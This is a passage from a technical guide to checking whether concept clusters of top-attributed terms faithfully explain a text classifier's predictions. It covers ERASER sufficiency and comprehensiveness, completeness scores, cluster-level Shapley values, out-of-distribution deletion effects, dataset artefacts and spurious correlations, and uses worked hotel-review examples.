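| On the list but in no cluster: refund, not, monday | 16 | 11.4% |
| Below the cutoff | 70 | 50.0% |

Printing the unclustered terms lets readers judge them. "Refund" makes up 10 of the 16 points and is easy to understand without a cluster, whereas "monday" may indicate a fault in the data.

The largest share of the score lies below the cutoff and is also the hardest to describe. Instead of sorting all the lower-ranked terms, the analyst can sample them with probability proportional to their scores and ask the annotators to apply the same definitions. If 6 of 20 sampled terms fit a cluster, about 30% of the 70 points, or 21 points, belong to the same themes. Cleanliness and staff would then account for about 75 of the 140 points, or 54%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If none of the 20 fits, the clusters probably account for little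 more than 39% of the total, and the remaining evidence either has themes that are not visible among the top terms or is too scattered to have any.

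## Whether the covered terms are enough to reproduce the predictions

The hotel clusters hold 39% of the positive attribution for complaints. Attribution scores explain the classifier's output on the full review, so the 39% doesn't measure what share of complaints the classifier could recognise from those words alone.

Suppose a review contains "dirty" and "filthy", either of which is enough for the classifier to output 1, and a cluster contains "dirty" but not "filthy". Each word has a Shapley value of ½, so the cluster covers half of the attribution. The classifier makes the same prediction from "dirty" alone, and also without "dirty". Now suppose another review contains "not clean", the classifier needs both words for its prediction, and a cluster contains only "not". That cluster also covers half of the attribution, but the classifier can't make the same prediction from "not" alone or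 without it.

### Keeping the clustered terms and removing them

To tell such cases apart, an analyst has to run the classifier on altered texts. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for methods that highlight the evidence behind a prediction, use two scores:

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r) \qquad\qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text $x$, $m(r)$ is the probability of that class when only the terms under test remain, and $m(x \setminus r)$ is its probability when those terms are removed. High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the terms. Despite the name, low sufficiency is better, because it means that the terms alone give almost the original probability. If a review's complaint probability is 0.90 from the full text, 0.85 from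 the clustered terms alone and 0.60 without them, sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.30.

A set of terms can do well on one test and badly on the other. DeYoung and colleagues ranked words with LIME and averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over several cutoffs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.19 and sufficiency 0.09, compared with 0.06 and 0.33 for a random ranking. On pairs of short sentences, where the classifier judged whether one followed from the other, comprehensiveness was 0.44 but sufficiency was 0.39. Removing the top words from these pairs greatly weakened the predictions, but those words alone were far from enough to reproduce them.

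LIME selects words separately for each document, whereas concept clusters are a fixed list, so a review may contain none of the listed terms. In the hotel corpus, 75 of the 150 flagged reviews contain a clustered term. If deleting the clustered terms makes the classifier stop flagging 45 of these 75, the clusters are decisive in 60% of the flagged reviews that contain a clustered term and in 30% of all flagged reviews. Le Bail and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of average because an average over all texts undervalues a concept that is rare but decisive where it occurs.

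Suppose the classifier is given only the clustered terms from each review. The 75 flagged reviews that contain none of these terms become blank, and the classifier doesn't flag blank texts. If it still flags 66 of the other 75, it reproduces 44% of its 150 complaint predictions. Of the 350 reviews it originally left unflagged, 333 become blank and stay unflagged. If 7 of the other 17 also stay unflagged, its predictions are unchanged for 406 of the 500 reviews, or 81%. But a program that never flagged anything would match the original predictions on 350 reviews, or 70%.

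### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, correct for guessing by rescaling accuracy so that chance counts as 0 and the full model as 1:

$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\bigl[y = \arg\max h(g(v(x)))\bigr] - a_r}{P\bigl[y = \arg\max f(x)\bigr] - a_r}$$

The classifier is $f$, the true class is $y$, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The concept scores $v(x)$ measure how closely each part of the text matches each concept. A small network $g$ maps these scores back to the kind of vector that the classifier's later layers, $h$, take as input. $\sup_g$ means using the best available $g$; in practice, the analyst trains $g$ while keeping $h$ fixed.

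Suppose a classifier is 92% accurate, guessing gives 50%, and the concepts alone give 80%. The full model gains 42 points over guessing and the concepts gain 30, so completeness is 30/42, or 71%. The guessing baseline is subtracted because otherwise guessing itself would score 50/92, or 54%, and the concepts would score 80/92, or 87%. When one class is much more common than the others, as in the hotel corpus, always predicting that class is a stricter baseline than random guessing. In the hotel example, rescaling the 81% agreement against the 70% baseline gives 11/30, or 37%.

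Yeh and colleagues tested their method on a convolutional network that classified film reviews with 90% accuracy. They used it to find four concepts, each represented by ten-word passages, and completeness was 0.97. Two concepts were negative, with frequent words such as "worst" and "not", and two were positive, with words such as "love" and "excellent". A high score is easier to reach with only two classes, because the concepts need to do little more than separate criticism from praise.

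Concepts can be relevant even when their completeness score is low. In an example from the same paper, each of $m$ concepts is present half the time, independently of the others, and the class depends on whether the number present is odd or even. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the class, so completeness is 0, and adding the last concept raises it to 1.

Completeness measures how much the concepts reveal about the class, and this can differ from how much the classifier uses them. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) makes this easier to see by working out the main term of the score for one concept, two classes, and the classifier's predictions in place of the true labels:

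$$S = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\,\bigr| \; P(c(x) = \ell)$$

In this formula $h(x)$ is the prediction, coded as +1 or −1, and $c(x)$ is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. For the hotel corpus, the concept is "contains a clustered term". It is present in 92 reviews, of which the classifier flags 75, so the average prediction is 58/92. It is absent from 408 reviews, of which the classifier flags 75, so the average is −258/408. The formula gives $S$ = 0.816. Flagging only the reviews that contain a clustered term would therefore match the classifier's decision 82% of the time.

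This 82% is almost the same as the 81% from showing the classifier only the clustered terms, but it is much weaker evidence because it was calculated without running the classifier on altered text. It would still be 82% if the classifier ignored the clustered terms and relied on other words in the same reviews.

Yeh and colleagues partly address this by adding text instead of removing it. They appended five short passages typical of one concept to every test review. The classifier's average prediction score, where higher means more positive, was 0.516 before the additions. It fell to 0.103 with passages from the first negative concept and to 0.364 with passages from the second, and it rose to 0.594 and 0.678 with the two positive concepts. The classifier clearly responds to this kind of text. But the second negative concept contributed slightly more to completeness than the first, even though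 it lowered the score less. Yeh and colleagues suspect that it picks up mild criticism that the first one misses.

### Predicting the output from five words

The test by Shi and colleagues works directly with words. They wanted to know whether the words that their Abstraction-Aggregation Network attended to were enough to predict its output. From the training documents they calculated an importance $p(w \mid \ell)$ for each word $w$ and predicted class $\ell$, based on attention. For each test document they took only the five most attended words, $d'$, and chose the class with the highest score:

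$$\text{score}(\ell) = \prod_{w \in d'} \bigl(p(w \mid \ell) + \lambda\bigr)$$

This is a Naive Bayes classifier. The constant $\lambda$, set to 1.0 or 1.2, keeps a class's score from falling to zero because of a single word that never occurred with that class.

| Data set | Same prediction as the network | Agreement rescaled for chance | Network's errors where they agree | Network's errors where they disagree |
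|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, five categories | 84.4% | 80% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| Film reviews | 85.5% | 71% | 5.1% | 21.2% |
| Beauty products | 84.7% | 69% | 4.5% | 16.0% |

For a version of BERT with ordinary attention, agreement was between 84.0% and 86.0%. The rescaled column corrects for chance in the same way as completeness, with chance at 20% for the five equally common news categories and 50% for the other data sets. After this correction, agreement using the five words is highest on news.

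The network made about four times as many errors where the two classifiers disagreed as where they agreed, so disagreement is a useful sign that the network may be wrong. The classifiers may disagree on documents whose most prominent words suggest one class while the rest of the text suggests another.

The agreement figures don't show that the rest of the text is unimportant. News articles in the study average 827 tokens, and Shi and colleagues never removed the top five words to see what the network would predict from the rest. Five different words from the same article might have predicted the output just as well.

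The choice of words can also reveal the prediction. The network processes the whole article before assigning attention, so the choice may carry information that the words themselves don't. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case, a system that highlights a full stop whenever its prediction is positive and a comma otherwise. A second classifier could reproduce those predictions perfectly from the punctuation. Concept clusters avoid this problem if the analyst fixes the list beforehand and tests it on new documents, because the classifier then doesn't select which words remain in each document.

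### Removing one concept at a time

A set of concepts can reproduce nearly every prediction even though removing any one of them has almost no effect. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, attribute this to concepts that occur alongside the evidence without being part of it. They compare such concepts to ice cream sales, which predict sunburn well because hot weather increases both, although banning ice cream wouldn't prevent sunburn.

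HI-Concept, a method by Zhao and colleagues, scores a text's vector on each of ten concepts, and a small network rebuilds the vector from the scores. The classifier's later layers then make a prediction from the rebuilt vector. To measure a concept's impact, Zhao and colleagues set its score to zero, rebuild the vector, run the later layers again and record how much the class probabilities change. The method is trained to find concepts with a large impact as well as to reproduce the predictions.

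The table compares HI-Concept on BERT with ConceptSHAP, Yeh and colleagues' method. The last column gives the change in the share of predictions reproduced, averaged over the ten concepts.

| Data set and method | Predictions reproduced | Change when one concept is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ConceptSHAP | 95.8% | 0.06 points |
| Film reviews, HI-Concept | 94.5% | 9.5 points |
| News, ConceptSHAP | 93.5% | 4.4 points |
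| News, HI-Concept | 99.9% | 10.5 points |

With the reward for impact switched off and everything else unchanged, the method still reproduced 99.9% of the predictions on news, but removing a concept changed that figure by only 3.0 points. Two sets of concepts can therefore reproduce predictions equally well yet differ more than threefold in how much each concept matters.

Part of HI-Concept's advantage may come from the rebuilding network. Training adjusts that network together with the concepts, so it can learn to exaggerate the effect of a missing concept, to which the original classifier may be less sensitive. Le Bail and colleagues ran both methods on seven language models. With DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, ConceptSHAP reproduced 98.0% of predictions, and removing one of its concepts changed only 0.5% of the predictions in texts where that concept was active. For HI-Concept, the figures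 were 99.7% and 33.8%. But HI-Concept's concepts were less readable. On all seven models, the texts that activated one of its concepts resembled one another less than those that activated a ConceptSHAP concept.

### Adding concepts until the set is complete

An analyst can also build up a set of concepts step by step and stop when it is good enough. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) does this with CT-CBM, which turns a fine-tuned classifier into one that predicts the class only from named concepts.

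CT-CBM starts from a list of candidate concepts and a record of which texts contain them, usually made by a language model. It ranks each candidate by its importance to the original classifier multiplied by how reliably a simple rule can detect it in the classifier's vectors. At least 99% of the training texts must contain one or more of the concepts it selects first. CT-CBM then trains two versions of a new classifier, one restricted to the concepts and one with an extra, unnamed channel for any other information. If the restricted version does less than 95% as well as the other, CT-CBM adds more concepts and tries again. Once the restricted version reaches 95%, CT-CBM removes the unnamed channel.

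| Data set (BERT) | Original accuracy | Accuracy from concepts | Number of concepts | Accuracy of concept detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 91.0% | 90.6% | 12 | 74.5% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99.4% | 99.5% | 18 | 92.9% |
| Legal texts | 95.6% | 96.1% | 13 | 80.2% |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 15 | 62.3% |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 92.7% | 14 | 84.5% |

A short list of concepts can match the accuracy of an earlier method that needed between 41 and 78. However, CT-CBM's stopping rule can miss a loss of accuracy, because it compares the concepts with the version that has the unnamed channel and never with the original classifier. On the medical abstracts, the set was classed as complete even though accuracy had fallen by 6 points.

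The last column also matters because if the new classifier often misjudges whether a medical concept is present, its concept scores may carry information other than the named concept. Bhan and colleagues call this leakage, and they include the unnamed channel partly to reduce it during training. The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues may have the same problem, since a graded concept score holds more information than a yes or no.

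CT-CBM produces a new classifier, which is a drawback for an auditor. But the auditor can use the same procedure with the existing classifier, adding one cluster at a time and running the classifier on the clustered terms after each addition. The hotel clusters cover only half of the flagged reviews, so they would fail CT-CBM's 99% requirement before the first test.

### Terms that can replace one another

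Removing concepts one at a time misses those that can substitute for each other, just as erasure scores "dirty" and "filthy" at 0 when either word is enough for the prediction. A cluster score that adds up single deletions, like the one in Caption Bottleneck Models, would give a cluster of these two words 0, even though deleting both changes the prediction.

Redundancy of this kind seems to be common. Hsia and colleagues gave a BERT classifier of film reviews only the top 10% of words, and on average it was still 85.8% confident in its original prediction. When they gave it the other 90% instead, its confidence was 77.7%, so the top words were almost sufficient for the prediction but far from necessary.

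Shapley values handle the two synonyms well, since the values add up to 1, which is the effect of deleting both words. The problem returns when words in different clusters can replace one another. Suppose a review also contains "rude", and any one of the three words is enough for an output of 1. Each word now gets ⅓, so cleanliness gets ⅔ and staff gets ⅓, even though deleting either cluster alone would leave the output at 1.

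An alternative is to treat each cluster as a single player, so that its words enter the text together. The Shapley formula is the same, with clusters in place of terms. Cleanliness and staff are then two players, and each gets ½ because either is enough on its own.

| Measure | Cleanliness (dirty, filthy) | Staff (rude) |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of deleting each word alone, added up | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of deleting the whole cluster | 0 | 0 |
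| Shapley values of the words, added up | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| Shapley value of the cluster as one player | ½ | ½ |
| Output from the cluster alone | 1 | 1 |

Adding up word scores gives a cluster a higher score for having many synonyms. If the guest had used nine words for dirt and one for rudeness, cleanliness would get 0.9 when its word scores were added, but still 0.5 when the cluster was treated as one player. The total coverage of 39% for the hotel clusters is a sum of word scores, so it has this bias.

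*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) proves that the two calculations agree if the model's output is a sum of separate parts, one for each group, and features in different groups are statistically independent. The paper describes these conditions as "rarely met". In its simulations with a linear model, the gap between the two calculations grew as the correlation between features rose. Independence matters here because the method estimates missing features from the ones that are present. If the analyst masks missing words instead, the first condition is enough.

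Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer adding up individual features' Shapley values, partly because treating groups as players takes much less computing. Going from 50 features to 5 groups cuts the number of subsets by a factor of more than 10 trillion. A hotel review needs only three players (cleanliness, staff and all the other words), so eight runs of the classifier give an exact answer. As with ordinary Shapley values, the results add up to the change in output, so an analyst can report them as percentages of that change.

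The drawback is that each cluster's share depends on how the analyst groups everything else. Suppose a review contains "rude" and three unclustered words, and any one of the four is enough to reproduce the prediction. If each word is a separate player, each gets ¼. If the analyst treats the three unclustered words as one player, "rude" gets ½. A summary that uses cluster-level values should therefore state how it grouped the remaining words, and ideally the analyst would calculate the shares both ways. A large difference means that the clusters and the other words provide overlapping evidence to the classifier.

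### Texts unlike the training data

One objection to all of these deletion tests is that they run the classifier on texts unlike any it has learned from. Deleting "dirty" from "the room was dirty" leaves "the room was". If the complaint probability falls, the cause may be the missing evidence, or the classifier may just be handling broken English badly. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that judges every normal sentence correctly but reverses its answer when there is no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" would reverse the answer, making "was" look like the evidence of praise.

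They also measured the problem by taking 10,000 Wikipedia passages and removing either one sentence or as many words scattered through the text. They compared BERT's vectors for the altered and original passages, using a distance that reflects how far one set of points must move to match the other. The distance was 4.1 for missing sentences and 8.6 for missing words. In a second experiment, they trained a program to tell altered texts from originals by their vectors. Across four kinds of text and four language models, it was much better at detecting five missing words than a missing sentence. For most of the models, it could barely detect a missing sentence.

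Hsia and colleagues showed how badly this can distort the scores. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was an original text, its highlighted words alone, or the text without those words. They then returned the real classifier's prediction for originals, complete confidence in the predicted class for highlighted words alone, and no confidence in that class for text without them. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of words chosen by attention from 0.18 to 0.89, while accuracy on the original reviews stayed the same. Even the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without this manipulation.

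The experiment shows that a classifier's behaviour on altered texts can be almost unrelated to its behaviour on real ones. It doesn't show that deletion tests usually mislead, because no ordinary classifier is built like the one in the experiment. But an auditor testing a vendor's classifier should keep in mind that the vendor could rig the result.

One remedy is to replace the clustered words with natural-sounding text instead of deleting them. Rychener and colleagues note that such methods depend heavily on the model that generates the new text. Given the rest of an angry review, a language model may well replace "dirty" with "filthy", which leaves the evidence in place. If the analyst rules out all complaints about dirt, the model may insert "clean" or "noisy", and the change in the prediction then includes the effect of the new word. Averaging over many replacements makes the result less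 dependent on any single word, but it still depends on the language model used.

Rychener and colleagues prefer to remove whole sentences. In a test of whether an explanation finds the sentence that decided a prediction, their method scored 89 out of 100 and LIME scored 38, each using ten altered texts. Removing whole sentences is less precise for clusters, because removing "The room was dirty and the receptionist was rude" takes out both hotel clusters at once. In a very short review, removing one sentence may take out everything.

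Retraining avoids giving the classifier unfamiliar input. The analyst deletes the cluster's terms from every training and test document, trains a new classifier and compares its accuracy with the original's. If accuracy drops by more than it varies between random seeds, the cluster carried information that the other words couldn't supply. If accuracy holds up, the analyst can't tell how much the original classifier relied on the cluster, because the new one may have learned to use "refund" where the original used "dirty". As Hsia and colleagues point out, the retrained model is no longer the one the analyst wanted to explain.

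The developer can also add copies of the training texts with random words masked, so that the classifier learns to handle gaps, but this only helps if it is done before the classifier goes into use. Random masking will seldom remove every word about dirt and leave the rest of the review intact, so the test texts may still be unlike the training texts. Zhao and colleagues avoid editing text by removing concepts from the classifier's vectors, but no real text might produce the altered vector.

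For a classifier already in use, the most practical safeguard is a control like the random rankings of DeYoung and colleagues. The analyst deletes the same number of unclustered words from each review, matched for frequency and part of speech, and counts how many predictions change. Suppose this stops the classifier from flagging 6 of the 75 covered reviews. Then about 6 of the 45 predictions that changed when the clustered terms were deleted might have changed because of the damage to the text. That leaves 39, or 26% of all flagged reviews. The control helps less when the analyst keeps only the clustered terms, because a "review" containing only the word "dirty" is much further from the training data than a review with one word missing. The 44% from that test is therefore less reliable than the 26%.

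## Whether a coherent cluster shows a concept the classifier learned

Deleting "dirty", "smell" and "stained" can show that the hotel classifier depends on those three words. Calling the cluster "cleanliness" is a stronger claim, because it implies that the classifier responds to dirt in general. If so, the classifier should also react to "grimy", and it shouldn't count "smell" against a hotel when a guest praises the smell of fresh bread.

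*Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) infers a learned concept from a list of top terms. In a RoBERTa model that detects machine-written text, the tokens with the highest SHAP scores for "machine-written" on local news included "charity" and "Sally". The paper concludes that language models invent wholesome stereotypes of community life and that the detector learned to flag them. That may be right, but a detector that had only memorised a few common names and nouns from machine-written stories could produce the same list.

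### From one word's score to a rule

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) show in *EXSUM* that a natural reading of the scores can be far from the truth. They start with a sentence from a film review that calls a script "memorable". A RoBERTa classifier rated the sentence positive, and SHAP gave "memorable" the highest score, 0.48, and "for" a score of −0.02. A reader might conclude that the classifier gives high scores to strongly positive words and ignores function words.

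ExSum, short for explanation summary, turns such a conclusion into a rule that an analyst can check on a whole corpus. The rule says which words it applies to and what range their scores should fall in. Here it applies to every word at least as positive as "memorable", such as "flawless" and "charming", according to sentiment ratings supplied with the data. The range is 0.48 to 1, on a scale where the largest score has size 1. For a fixed range $B$, the three quality measures are

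$$\text{coverage} = P(u \in A) \qquad \text{validity} = P(e(u) \in B \mid u \in A) \qquad \text{sharpness} = 1 - P(e(u) \in B)$$

where $u$ is a random occurrence of a word, $e(u)$ is its attribution score, and $A$ is the set of occurrences the rule applies to. Coverage in this sense is the share of words that the rule makes a claim about. Validity is how often the claim is true. Sharpness is high when few words of any kind have scores in the range, so a vague rule gets a low value.

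The "memorable" rule covered 1.6% of words and was right about 3.1% of those (its validity), with a sharpness of 99.8%. To raise validity to 90.4%, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to −0.01 to 1, which lowered sharpness to 28.6%. About 71% of all words fall in that range, so a reader learns little from the wider rule about positive words in particular.

The classifier usually counts strongly positive words in a film's favour, but by widely varying amounts. Only 3.1% of them reached the cutoff, which was the top score in one sentence, but that is about 15 times the rate for all words (0.2%). A later rule, with a somewhat lower bar for "strongly positive", predicted only that the score would be at least 0.01, and it was right 91.9% of the time.

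In another case, Zhou and colleagues noticed that several actors' and directors' names had positive scores and wrote a rule for people's names. When they checked the rule, about nine in ten of the scores lay between −0.06 and 0.1, so a cluster called "famous names" would have been based on a few memorable examples.

An analyst can test the hotel clusters in the same way. Suppose the rule is that every cleanliness word scores at least 0.2 towards a complaint. If the rule holds for 37 of the 40 occurrences of "dirty", 9 of the 10 occurrences of "stained" and 11 of the 20 occurrences of "smell", validity is 57/70, or 81%. Without "smell" it is 46/50, or 92%, which suggests looking more closely at "smell".

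### Negation and second meanings

A word list treats each word as having the same meaning wherever it occurs, but negation can change that meaning. In the film classifier, words such as "not" and "nothing" almost always had negative scores, whatever the sentiment of the words they modified. A list that puts "bad" under criticism and leaves "not" unclustered therefore misdescribes "not bad", which is mild praise. Adding phrases to the list helps with "not clean" but not with "I wouldn't call it clean".

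Second meanings can cause similar trouble, even for fragments of words. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) studied a BERT classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments. The classifier flagged a harmless comment that ended with "ck". Similar training comments contained swear words that people had broken up with spaces and symbols, leaving "ck" separate. An annotator could reasonably put "ck" under swearing, but the classifier reacted to the two letters even where nobody had sworn.

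Reading a random sample of each term's occurrences catches many of these cases. Validity then shows how common they are.

### Themes that come from the data

A cluster can describe the classifier accurately and still exist because of how the texts were collected. In Shi and colleagues' news classifier, "boston" was the third most important keyword for business, after "inc" and "corp", and "massachusetts", "cambridge" and "somerville" were also in the top 20. The researchers checked the data and found that many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*.

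Clustering made this harder to see. "Boston" appeared both in the unit interpreted as corporations and at the top of the unit for locations, and it looks natural in both. In one article about an investment firm based in Boston, the corporations unit put about four fifths of its attention on "com" and "boston". The article ended with a notice directing subscribers to bostonglobe.com, so some of the terms grouped under "corporations" probably came from the newspaper's web address.

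The same study found a second artefact in film reviews. The two most important keywords for praise were "8" and "7", and "9" came fifth, because many reviewers write a score such as "8 out of 10".

Ebert and colleagues found these ratings automatically by clustering documents instead of terms. They scored every token by the length of its gradient and represented each review by the scores of its five highest-scoring tokens, with zeros for the rest of the vocabulary. They then ran K-means on 2,500 reviews that a BERT classifier had classified as negative. Four of the five clusters were full of words like "awful" and "boring". The top terms in the fifth were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2".

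| Representation of each review | Share of the best cluster that contains a rating | Share of reviews with ratings that it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Five highest attribution scores | 98% | 50% |
| Words weighted by association with the predicted class | 12% | 19% |
| Average word embedding | 16% | 13% |
| BERT's vector for the whole review | 12% | 58% |

About 10% of these reviews contained a rating, so the other three representations did little better than chance. The association measure failed because a digit such as "3" occurs in both good and bad reviews. The successful method still missed half of the ratings, mostly in reviews where no more than one of the five top tokens was a digit.

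The toxicity data contained a similar artefact. More than 1% of the test comments followed an automatic template beginning "redirect talk:", and the template apparently pushed the classifier strongly towards labelling a comment harmless.

An analyst can look for such artefacts by breaking down each cluster's documents by source, author and format. If nearly every occurrence of "boston" comes from one newspaper, the cluster needs a different label. The analyst can also clean the text and repeat the analysis. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) measured how well a simple classifier could spot machine-written text from 27 surface features, such as the rates of punctuation and line breaks, without using any words. On three sets of scientific writing, four features alone had an AUC of 0.943 to 0.997. AUC is the chance of ranking a random machine-written text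 above a random human-written one, so guessing would score 0.5.

The paper distinguishes traces of how the data was prepared, which are always spurious, from real differences in style, which are legitimate evidence. Even real differences in style may not carry over to new texts. *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026) found that lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text, isn't a universal marker of machine writing.

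### A concept, a shortcut or both

It is reasonable to call the film ratings a concept, because a rating like "4/10" gives the reviewer's verdict more plainly than any adjective, and a human reader would use it too. A classifier that can tell ratings from other numbers, such as the one in "3 hours", has learned something true about reviews.

Ratings could be called a shortcut because they let the classifier ignore the rest of the review. The cluster then doesn't show how the classifier handles reviews without ratings, which may be most of the reviews it is given. When Shi and colleagues applied a film-review model to beauty-product reviews, it reached 71% accuracy, compared with about 93% for models trained on beauty-product reviews. The loss of useful ratings may explain part of the gap, though much of the other vocabulary also differs.

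Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer two quantities that help to settle such disputes:

$$\text{PN} = P\bigl(Y_{X \neq x} \neq y \mid X = x,\, Y = y\bigr) \qquad \text{PS} = P\bigl(Y_{X = x} = y \mid X \neq x,\, Y \neq y\bigr)$$

$Y$ is the true class, and the subscript marks an edit to the text that changes or inserts the feature $x$. The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that changing the feature would change the true class. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that inserting it would produce the class. Both are properties of the task, so they describe what the classifier ought to do.

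| Feature | Necessity | Sufficiency | What a good classifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Titanic" in a film review | low | low | ignores it |
| "boston" in a business article | low | low | ignores it |
| "not" in a film review | high | low | combines it with other words |
| "2/10" in a film review | depends on the rest | high | uses it, but can manage without it |

Joshi and colleagues discuss "Titanic" and "not", and their reasoning also applies to "Boston" and "2/10". A business article is still about business if "Boston" is replaced with "Denver". Adding "2/10" to a neutral review makes it negative, so the rating is strong evidence by their definition.

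A concept is something the classifier responds to consistently, while a shortcut is something it shouldn't depend on for the job at hand. Film ratings can be both. "Boston" is a shortcut for almost any job, but it is a concept only if the classifier treats places around the city alike. The classifier might instead have memorised a few place names and a web address.

### When almost every word correlates with the class

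Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a much stricter view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the class is spurious. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

They also explain why such correlations are nearly unavoidable. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative texts, but the people producing the data discard a fraction $r$ of the negative texts that contain it and draw again. The share of texts with "amazing" that are positive becomes

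$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With $r = 0.1$ the share is 52.6%. To decide whether an observed share $\hat p$ could be chance, they calculate

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $p_0$ is the share expected without bias and $n$ is the number of occurrences. After correcting for the 28,000 words they tested, $z$ must be about 5. A share of 52.6% reaches that at roughly 9,000 occurrences, so collecting more data from the same biased source makes more words significant.

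Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Very many words passed, including "for", "to" and "near". They then gave a trained classifier inputs of one word each. On average, it gave each class a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with that class than for the 50 least associated. The gap was only 2 points on RTE, a similar collection with about a hundredth of the data. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect may differ in real sentences.

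Terms associated with a class are easy to find in a large corpus. With enough hotel reviews, "towel", "lobby" and "lift" would each correlate with one class or the other, and an analyst could group them into a coherent theme. A top-k list partly guards against this because its terms have large effects on the classifier, not just detectable correlations with the class.

Several researchers reject the claim that all these correlations are equally suspect. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) gives the example of "the pizza was amazing" in a dataset where reviewers tend to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. Changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't affect the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. He also shows that a word can matter without correlating with the class at all. If half of the positive sentences and half of the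 negative ones contain a negation, neither the adjective nor the negation predicts the class by itself, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. He concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing the data until no word predicts the class is not a sufficient remedy, because a classifier can still memorise pairs of words. In a training set of "very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad", each word is equally common in both classes, but a classifier that has memorised "very good" as praise will misjudge "not very good". They also think complete balance is undesirable, because people rely on default meanings when the context leaves something open.

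The replies are more useful for auditing a practical classifier. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify reviews accurately. Their objection applies when the goal is to test whether a machine understands language. A hotel classifier that treats "dirty" as evidence of a complaint is working as it should, as long as it also accounts for "not".

### Testing terms that are not on the list

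Removal tests show whether listed terms matter. Ebert and colleagues tested both removal and insertion with the ten terms that had the highest average scores in toxic comments. Inserting one of these terms at a random place in a harmless comment raised the probability of toxicity by 0.41 on average, and masking them in toxic comments lowered it by 0.34. For words chosen by their statistical association with toxicity, insertion raised the probability by 0.31 and masking lowered it by 0.22. For a published list of identity terms, the changes were 0.06 and 0.12.

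This is strong evidence that the classifier reacts to those ten terms, but the results would look the same if it reacted to no other insult.

Suppose a classifier decides which messages to a school should go to the nurse, and its top-k list contains ten illness words, including "flu" and "fever". To find out whether it has learned about illness, an analyst tries different words in the same sentence, such as "Sam has ___ today". The table gives invented probabilities for three possible classifiers.

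| Words inserted | Learned illness | Learned ten words | Learned reasons for absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed illnesses: flu, a fever | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Unlisted illnesses: mumps, tonsillitis | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Other reasons for absence: a funeral, a court date | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Neutral words: choir, football | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A simple measure of generalisation is the effect of the unlisted members as a share of the effect of the listed ones:

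$$G = \frac{\bar f_{\text{unlisted}} - \bar f_{\text{neutral}}}{\bar f_{\text{listed}} - \bar f_{\text{neutral}}}$$

$G$ is 0.85 for the first classifier and 0.15 for the second. It is also 0.85 for the third, although that classifier has learned something broader than illness. Only the row with funerals and court dates shows this, so the test needs words from neighbouring themes as well as neutral ones.

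A common illness word may be missing from the list because the classifier ignores it, while a rare one may just have occurred too seldom to score highly. The analyst should choose the unlisted words from the cluster's definition before seeing their scores, and report common and rare ones separately. If $G$ is low only for the rare words, the reason may just be that the underlying language model has barely learned them.

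### Swapping words in real documents

Template sentences are easy to control but unlike most real texts, so the analyst should also edit real documents. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of test. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the class, such as replacing "Boston" with "Denver", and the prediction should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that reverses the true class, such as replacing "dirty" with "spotless", and the prediction should change too. Replacing "dirty" with "grimy" is an invariance test of the cleanliness cluster.

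Joshi and colleagues point out that a swap can mislead when the feature is necessary. If replacing "not" changes the prediction, that isn't a fault in the classifier, because the true class has probably changed too. To test whether "not" alone decides the prediction, the analyst has to keep it and change the words around it, and those new words can cause errors of their own.

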